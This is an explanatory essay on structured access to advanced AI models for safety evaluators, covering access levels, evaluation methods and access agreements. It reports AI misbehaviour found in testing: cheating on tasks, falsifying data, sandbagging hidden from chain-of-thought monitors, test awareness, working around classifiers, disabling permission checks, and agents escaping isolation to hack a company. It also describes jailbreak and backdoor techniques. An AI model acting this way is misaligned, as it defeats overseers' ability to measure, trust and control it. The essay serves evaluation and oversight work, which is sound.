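# Structured access to advanced AI models for safety evaluators and researchers

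## What is structured access, and who needs it?

Structured access lets chosen outsiders use or study an advanced AI model without giving them a copy. The model normally stays on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders reach it through an interface, under conditions that specify who may log in, for what purpose, how often, and with which safety filters on. The developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access. Companies give this access to safety testers, who want to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and to security teams, who want a model to search their own software for flaws.

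The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or writing text. A *system* is the product people use, which combines one or more models with a chat window, content filters and other software. *Weights* are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that shape its answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An *API* (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a researcher can use a script to put ten thousand questions to a model instead of typing them. A model is *closed* if outsiders can reach it only through a chat product or an API, and *open*, or more exactly *open-weight*, if anyone can download the weights.

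*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI model: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. The public may not know that a fully closed model exists. Each step towards openness makes outside auditing easier and misuse harder to control. Structured access falls in the middle of this range, and Solaiman thinks an API suits it well because researchers can work while the developer tracks what they do.

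The step from API to download matters more than the others because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a developer cannot close a model once it is open. A developer that keeps its model closed can still open it later. Developers also don't always control when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service launched.

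### From GPT-2 to the research API

The modern argument about release began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full trained model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave fear of malicious use as the reason. The company released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, mainly weights), then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the pauses were meant to allow time to study risks and benefits before each larger release.

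During the wait, OpenAI gave four research organisations the unreleased full GPT-2 model to analyse. This was an early version of what safety evaluators now ask for. Cornell University studied how far people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and found that they could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after the model was trained further. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It is hard to say how much the delay achieved, since by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

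Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named structured access and developed its theory. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that GPT-2 was not an example of it. OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish and when, which Shevlane calls selective disclosure, and the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. In Shevlane's account, a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and developers who share it as information never find a point where users know enough to do good with it but too little to do harm.

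Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full model, while the others could not generate any text. A developer also cannot recall a file after releasing it, and recipients can pass it on.

Structured access lets people use a model, within limits, without giving them a copy of it. This takes two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. They can be technical, such as training the model to avoid certain subjects, or procedural, such as vetting applicants. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building another like it. Use controls achieve little without these, since a user who can retrain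 the model can remove its restrictions. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could block customers who broke the rules.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer in charge, with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane had two replies. First, open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it, so it spreads power less than people suppose. Second, governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, including a minimum that developers must grant to outside researchers. The first reply seems right, though it is only a partial answer. The second described institutions that mostly did not exist, and four years later they are still underdeveloped. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility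 Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) was still proposing that regulators, rather than developers, should run the tiers of access.

Governments have not always intervened in the way Shevlane hoped. When a developer can revoke access for safety reasons, a state can also order it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily suspended both models for every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, treats the order as part of a wider shift of access decisions into national security.

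Shevlane mentioned outside researchers mainly as people for whom developers might one day build better interfaces. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers get. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what access researchers needed. They coded 66 AI safety papers by the kind of access each had relied on and interviewed 12 researchers.

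Of the 37 papers by researchers at companies, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built. Of the 18 papers by academics, one studied such a model, ten used open-source models, five used an API, and two mixed several kinds of access. Seven interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight interviewees complained that they lacked information about the models. The report cites one author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

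Evaluation was the least constrained field. Five of the six papers that worked only through an API were evaluations, since a tester can learn a lot by asking questions and reading answers. The interviewees doubted that this would be enough for later models. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would provide more information about the model, the probabilities behind each word of output, versions that do not change during a study, and the ability to train the model further.

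The sample started only from the publications of five AI organisations and the papers citing them, as of April 2023. It also leaves out projects that researchers gave up, because it includes only published papers. The interviews partly make up for that omission, but there were only 12.

The meaning of "structured access" has changed. Shevlane used the term to argue for limiting what the general public could access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a way of giving evaluators more access than they had. Both meanings are still in use, and people discussing access misunderstand each other when they have different ones in mind.

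### Three groups at the same door

RUSI distinguishes three communities that want access to the most capable models: governments, independent evaluators, and the cybersecurity researchers and companies that defend systems against attack. A developer could give all three the same access, an ordinary login to its newest model.

Cybersecurity defenders would benefit most from structured access. The best-known case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use a model with restricted availability to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. A security team needs a strong model that will discuss how an attacker might exploit a bug. It has little need to know how the developer trained the model. If the model points to a flaw, the team can check the code and repair it, which is useful whatever else the model can do.

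An evaluator with that login is in a worse position, because it has to find out the most the model can do and what the model does without being asked. If the model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have written one. Charnock and colleagues note that query limits may also leave too few results for sound statistics.

The evaluation organisation METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives an idea of what else is needed. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. It also provided the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which users often see only in summary), a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

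Even then, METR could not get a reliable result for its main measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated on many tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) considered neither figure robust and relied partly on other information OpenAI had shared, including benchmark scores and reports of incidents inside the company, which access to the model alone would not have revealed.

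METR did all this by invitation and under a non-disclosure agreement, and told readers not to mistake the result for formal oversight. A government supervisor, by contrast, has to determine whether a company has met its duties. Chatting with the model helps only a little with that, so the supervisor needs documents and the power to demand them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can request information under Article 91 and evaluate models under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. However, RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator.

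Some government bodies are instead responsible for defending against attacks. They want early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and for that purpose their needs look much like an evaluator's.

### What independent evaluators do

Developers test their own models extensively, with more access to the models' internals than any outside evaluator gets. But they work quickly and under commercial pressure, which is the usual argument for having outsiders test the models too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report supported by Google, describes four kinds of assessment.

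*Dangerous capability tests* assess whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for example by helping to develop a biological weapon or by automating a cyberattack. *Propensity tests* assess whether the model tends to deceive, flatter, sabotage its task or game the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is an example, although METR found it while measuring capability. In *safeguard tests*, evaluators try to bypass the model's protections, typically with prompts called jailbreaks. *Human uplift studies* measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers give one group the model and another group, say, only an internet connection, set both the same task, and compare how they do.

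These tests require different things from the developer. A capability test works best with the safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do, while a safeguard test needs them on. An uplift study needs human participants and time to run. A developer that has "given evaluators access" may therefore have made only one of these tests possible. Hurel and colleagues found no agreed minimum level of access.

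### The main bodies

Two independent organisations, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Apollo Research, come up often. METR focuses on how well AI can carry out long tasks by itself and on the risk of losing control of it. It tests closed models in partnership with their developers, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR's *Evaluation reports* list no company involvement for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

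The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does much the same work as independent evaluators and assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, the US government shifted CAISI's mandate towards national security.

In the EU, two bodies do this work for different purposes. The AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, with technical assistance from METR. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, helps member states and EU institutions protect their networks, so its interest in these models is closer to a defender's than a regulator's.

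## How is access graded, and what does each level let an evaluator do?

METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR used an API that showed the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had no access before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic could truthfully say that outsiders tested the model before release, but readers would learn very little from that about what those testers could have found.

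Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in January 2026 to make such statements more exact. Its three dimensions are how deeply an evaluator can use and inspect the model, how much the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They built it from published evaluation reports, earlier research (some of it on open-weight models) and discussions with experts. They designed it for tests of dangerous capabilities, though most of it also applies to tests of how a model tends to behave.

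### Black-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. Black-box access can still be fairly broad. Charnock and colleagues include not only the finished model but also helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, the ability to turn the classifiers on or off, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), since none of these exposes the model's internals.

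A helpful-only version lets an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to answer a question or unwilling to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well under the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than the experts, depending on how it would have answered those questions. A helpful-only version would give the evaluator actual answers to mark.

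Classifiers can also spoil the same test, because they are separate from the model and can block a question that a helpful-only model would have answered. Evaluators who can turn the classifiers off avoid this problem, and they can roughly measure how much the classifiers protect by comparing results with them on and off. Access to checkpoints helps evaluators find out whether a behaviour appeared or disappeared late in training. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deception and sabotage, it compared a checkpoint representative of the final model with previous ones.

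Raw chain of thought helps an evaluator interpret a result. A model that fails a hacking task may have tried and got stuck, or it may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reasoning sometimes shows which happened. Developers grant this access unevenly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for the UK AI Security Institute whether models would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

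Summaries of the reasoning are a poor replacement for the full reasoning. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

When Apollo Research tested the same model, seeing its reasoning gave Apollo much more reason to doubt a low rate of misbehavior than the outputs alone would have. According to *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, two of them with visible chain of thought. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41–51% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

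The chain of thought is also becoming a less reliable source for evaluators, because models can increasingly control what they write in it. OpenAI tested how well its models can follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words in it. For chains of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI then told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes and fewer than 11% of Astra's. Because OpenAI had instructed Astra to do this, the result shows Astra's ability to hide deliberate mistakes, not its inclination to do so.

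### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to the model's workings. Charnock and colleagues include control over how the model picks its next word, the probabilities it assigns to possible words, the safety classifiers' responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and a view of some activations.

Fine-tuning means training the model a little further. An evaluator might train it on examples of compliance to remove refusals, or on examples of well-solved tasks to bring out a skill that prompting had missed. Either gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, the test also shows what a customer could make the model do.

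Access to classifier scores helps evaluators test safeguards. A tester who sees only that a filter blocked two versions of an attack can't tell which came closer to getting through. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to classifier scores and documentation of how its safeguards fit together. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the scores helped testers refine their attacks, and the documentation let them target likely weak points instead of searching without guidance.

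Activations are the numbers that a model computes in its inner layers while it processes text. Researchers read them with a *probe*. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a simple kind. The researchers ran an open model on text from tests and on text from ordinary use, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. By measuring how far the activations for a new prompt lie along this direction, a researcher can estimate whether the model represents the prompt as a test, even when a test doesn't come up in its written reasoning.

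White-box access lets the evaluator change the model's internals as well as read them. For example, the evaluator can use *steering* to suppress the internal direction associated with being tested, then rerun the task to see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic has done this in-house, and some forms of misbehaviour increased.

Gradients, another white-box tool, measure how much a chosen output would shift if an input or an internal value changed slightly. With them, a tester can calculate which changes to a jailbreak are most likely to work, instead of trying one rewording after another. White-box access also includes fine-tuning with a custom *loss function*, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. This lets an evaluator train the model towards a particular suspected behaviour, rather than only training it to imitate examples. With full access to the classifiers, the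 evaluator can also attack them separately from the model.

The developer can provide all of this without handing over the weights. The evaluator can send instructions through an API and receive activations or gradients back, or work on the developer's premises. However, deeper access makes theft easier.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort information into four groups: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. Developers can disclose more or less in each group. For test results, the lowest level is a yes-or-no assurance that the outside evaluators' findings don't contradict the developer's own. OpenAI has given METR this kind of assurance. The highest level is full reports with transcripts, which let an evaluator check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

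An evaluator can base most of an evaluation on information from the developer. METR based its view of Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests on a small number of tasks. Evaluators often cannot verify what a developer tells them, which limits how independent such an assessment can be.

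Evaluators also have information to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train the model on them. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the developer may want to know what the evaluator is running on the developer's servers, while the evaluator wants to know how the model is built.

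An evaluator with three weeks or less of access can usually run only the tests it already has. Designing new tests, fixing those that break and repeating those with odd results take longer. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The timing of access also matters, because a developer may keep changing the model or its safeguards while outsiders test them. After six hours of expert effort, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of bypassing its safeguards that worked across all types of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. More time before the last change would not have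 helped those evaluators, who needed time after it.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
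|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for each possible next token); fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to classifiers |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded; areas covered by safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the developer selected and filtered them |
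| Set-up | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections; run-time settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules for staff access |
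| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates; low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 to be clearly feasible for developers today. They argue that it adds little security risk, and that interfaces, contracts and precautions common in other industries can manage the remaining risk. There is also precedent, as OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers detailed information about their safeguards.

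However, these precedents come from different years and models, and Charnock and colleagues cite no evaluator who had all of AL2 at once. In practice, evaluators often don't get even AL1 access. METR had Mythos 5.1 for ten days, half the AL1 minimum, and Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days, less than a sixth of it. AL2 is probably technically feasible, but developers have been slower to give evaluators time, which depends on release schedules and staff.

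In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had used white-box access on open models but had not piloted it on closed ones. Published evidence suggests this is still true in early December. In May, Apollo Research and the AI auditing institute AVERI were still asking developers for activations and for versions of models steered to be less aware of tests, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In September, METR could see Mythos 5.1's reasoning, but the system card presents the analyses of the model's internals as part of Anthropic's own assessment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra credits the UK AI Security Institute with four tests of the model's reasoning, none of which needed access to its internals. The conclusion is provisional because a confidential pilot would not appear in documents like these.

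In the nearest thing to a pilot, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran the UK AI Security Institute's tool for reading activations on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the tool inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), who work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave's encryption added 33–38% to the running time. The trial is some evidence that this kind of access can work at full scale, though no developer of a closed model took part.

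### The odds of catching a rare behaviour

The three levels hardly differ in time, yet time can decide whether an evaluator sees a problem at all. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, and an evaluator can do 1,000 runs a day. If *p* is the chance of the behaviour in one run and *n* is the number of runs, then the chance of no sighting in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one sighting is the remainder:

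1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the behaviour has a 0.0001 probability of appearing in any one run (*p* = 0.0001), an evaluator doing 1,000 runs a day has a 39% chance of seeing it in five days and an 86% chance in twenty. The chance would be 63% in the ten days METR had with Mythos 5.1, and 26% in the three days Apollo had with Astra. The evaluator would need about 30 days to reach 95%.

Finding nothing in 5,000 runs is weak evidence, because an evaluator can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,670, which is six times the rate in the example.

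Rates this low matter in practice. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers, and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Behavior that rare would still occur up to 100 times a day in a model that does a million runs a day for customers.

Log-probabilities offer a way to avoid much of the waiting. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to compute when the numbers are tiny:

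log P(reply) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …

If the worrying reply is four tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the probability of the whole reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can feed in that reply and read the token probabilities can calculate this with one query. An evaluator who can only sample replies would need ten days on average to see it once.

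The method requires an interface that returns probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, including tokens the model would rarely choose. Charnock and colleagues define the item as seeing the log-probabilities of output tokens, but an interface could meet that definition by returning log-probabilities only for text the model has just generated.

It also works best when the exact words matter, as with a multiple-choice answer or a "yes". A model can agree to help with an attack in thousands of ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability that it agrees. If the model reasons before it replies, the reply's probability depends on the reasoning, so the evaluator has to sample many chains of thought and average over them.

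Long agent tasks are harder still. An agent asked to repair software may take 200 steps, reading files, running commands and reacting to error messages. It could sabotage the work at many of those steps, in more ways than anyone can list. Any particular complete record of a run is also extremely unlikely. The error messages come from the computer, not the model, so the evaluator has to run the task to get them.

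Log-probabilities can still help at a single point in a run. For example, the evaluator can stop a recorded run just before the agent might disable a security log and calculate the probability of that one command. This gives the chance that the agent issues the command once it reaches that point, but not how often it gets there. For most of the task the evaluator must still sample runs, and agent runs are slow. At 50 runs a day, 20 days give 1,000 runs and about a 10% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs.

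### Why more time can't replace deeper access

Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer can partly make up for limited access in one dimension by giving more in another. Log-probabilities let an evaluator with only a few days use fewer samples, and good documentation saves it from rediscovering what the developer already knows. Charnock and colleagues still conclude that the dimensions don't appear to be substitutable. These positions are compatible because more access in one dimension can make up for a shortage of samples, but not for the lack of something that no number of samples would supply.

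If a classifier blocks every instance of a behaviour, the evaluator observes *p* = 0, and the chance of seeing the behaviour in *n* runs, 1 − (1 − 0)^*n*, is zero however large *n* is. A month of testing with the filters on therefore cannot show what the model could do for someone who got past them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more runs will make the estimate more precise but will not remove the bias.

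Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Backdoors are very hard to find through prompts alone, even with the full training data, and easier to find with access to the model's internals.

Deep access is also useful only if evaluators have enough time, and it can make each run slower. In one configuration that McCann-Sayles and Verma report, attaching the tool for reading activations increased the time for a job from 0.445 seconds to 1.567 seconds, not counting any delay from the enclave. At that rate, about three and a half times slower, an evaluator who could do 1,000 ordinary runs a day might manage fewer than 300. If a developer grants white-box access but keeps the testing window at one week, the evaluator may have too few runs to learn much about rare behaviour.

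### A second way to divide access

Hurel and colleagues divided access differently in their RUSI report of May 2026, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. Where Charnock and colleagues begin with depth, they begin with what the evaluator touches, and list seven types:

- the model's outputs, including its reasoning
- its internals, to read
- its internals, to change
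- its configuration, such as the system prompt
- training and evaluation data
- the tools, networks and login credentials around the model
- the computers it runs on

They then assign the data within each type to AL1, AL2 or AL3.

This division suits security planning because reading a model's internals and changing them carry different risks. It also covers things that Charnock and colleagues treat lightly or omit. An agent with a live network connection and working passwords can do harm that a chatbot cannot, however much of its activations the evaluator can see. However, the list has no entry for time.

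The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues takes its three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, but the two versions differ. Charnock and colleagues place raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL1, while the RUSI report places them in AL2. A developer that provides only final answers and basic documentation could therefore claim AL1 under the RUSI version but not under the original. Charnock and colleagues also describe a limited view of activations as grey-box access but leave activations out of AL2, whereas the RUSI report includes selected activations at that level.

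The levels also bundle items that a particular evaluator may not want together. Apollo Research's minimum for testing deception is raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations, which span all three levels of the original scheme. Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. That standard would rise as developers' methods improve, without anyone having to keep revising a fixed list.

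Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they worked out what counts as normal and advanced access from public documents, and that developers may give evaluators more or less than those documents record. METR, for example, noted that its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on another source of information that it could not disclose. Charnock and colleagues also matched their levels to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice using their own interpretation, which others may dispute. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a score, because an agreement that lists the model version, the items of access and the number of days leaves much less room for misunderstanding than one that says only "AL2".

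## What do access agreements contain?

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate their contracts privately, one at a time, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, even regulators seldom see the terms. Outsiders learn about these terms mainly when an evaluator chooses to describe its own. METR described its terms twice in 2026, both times including those that limited its work.

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, released AEF-1, the closest thing to a common standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. An evaluator needs to be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to see its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

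Evaluators cannot impose these conditions, so a developer can still offer less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped write the standard, promises to tell readers when its access was too limited to assess a model properly.

### Scope, people and rate limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms they agreed for this access.

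The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded the agents' earlier use of secret message boards during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

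A clause like this protects the developer from an open-ended search of its records and lets the evaluator plan. However, it meant that METR could explain how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI could now prevent another attack.

An agreement can include a rule for handling unforeseen requests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies arrangements in which evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. It recommends that developers grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason.

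METR's visit shows how much an extension can matter. The original plan was two days. METR had no right to more time, but OpenAI generously invited the team back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received a much fuller set of 1,196. METR learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

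Agreements can also restrict access to named, vetted people, who may have to use the company's laptops while it logs what they do. This makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, but limiting who has access can leave too few people to do the work. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". METR does not say who decided on a team of three.

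A rate limit caps how much text an evaluator can send to a model and receive from it in a given time. It protects the developer's servers, but it also reduces the number of tests an evaluator can run during the access period, which makes rare behaviour easier to miss. OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, processing them all once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Evaluators might need to process them again for each new question about the data.

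### Keeping the model the same

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several practical obstacles to testing, including very low rate limits, short testing periods, API bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and very large, slow models that time out before they answer. Developers also update models partway through evaluations, and they introduce new reasoning settings without warning, which can break tests that worked before. When their servers are overloaded, some developers switch users to a weaker or *quantised* model (a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely) without telling them.

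Several of these faults make the model look less capable than it is. Suppose the full model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and a substitute solves 30%. If the substitute handles a third of the runs, the evaluator will measure 50% and may never find out why. Timeouts also lower the score if the evaluator counts them as failures. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating the model is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it.

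A good agreement names a fixed version of the model and requires the developer to report any change. Evaluators have limited means of detecting changes themselves, although a tool called stampr-AI looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a model behind an API. The drawback of a fixed version is that the developer may later release a different one. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a helpful-only version with the filters off, and then reports which versions it tested.

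Sometimes the evaluator cannot use the relevant model at all. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read the agents' actions and reasoning, but could not rerun the agents under different conditions to test explanations of their behavior.

### Confidentiality and publication

A confidentiality clause protects trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. It can also conceal that a test took place. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders usually can't tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work.

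The developer's rights over a report before publication have the most direct effect on what readers learn. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports for the company's approval. In its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR secured the right to publish without approval. It sent the companies a draft a week beforehand to notify them, and made small changes in response to their comments.

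The companies still had considerable power. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left before then, readers would not know, and the published results could make the industry look safer than it is.

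OpenAI kept broader rights over the Hugging Face report. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report included more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits.

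METR's main protection was a statement at the front of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This is useful because METR had seen the removed material and put its reputation behind the statement, but readers still have to accept METR's judgement of what was important.

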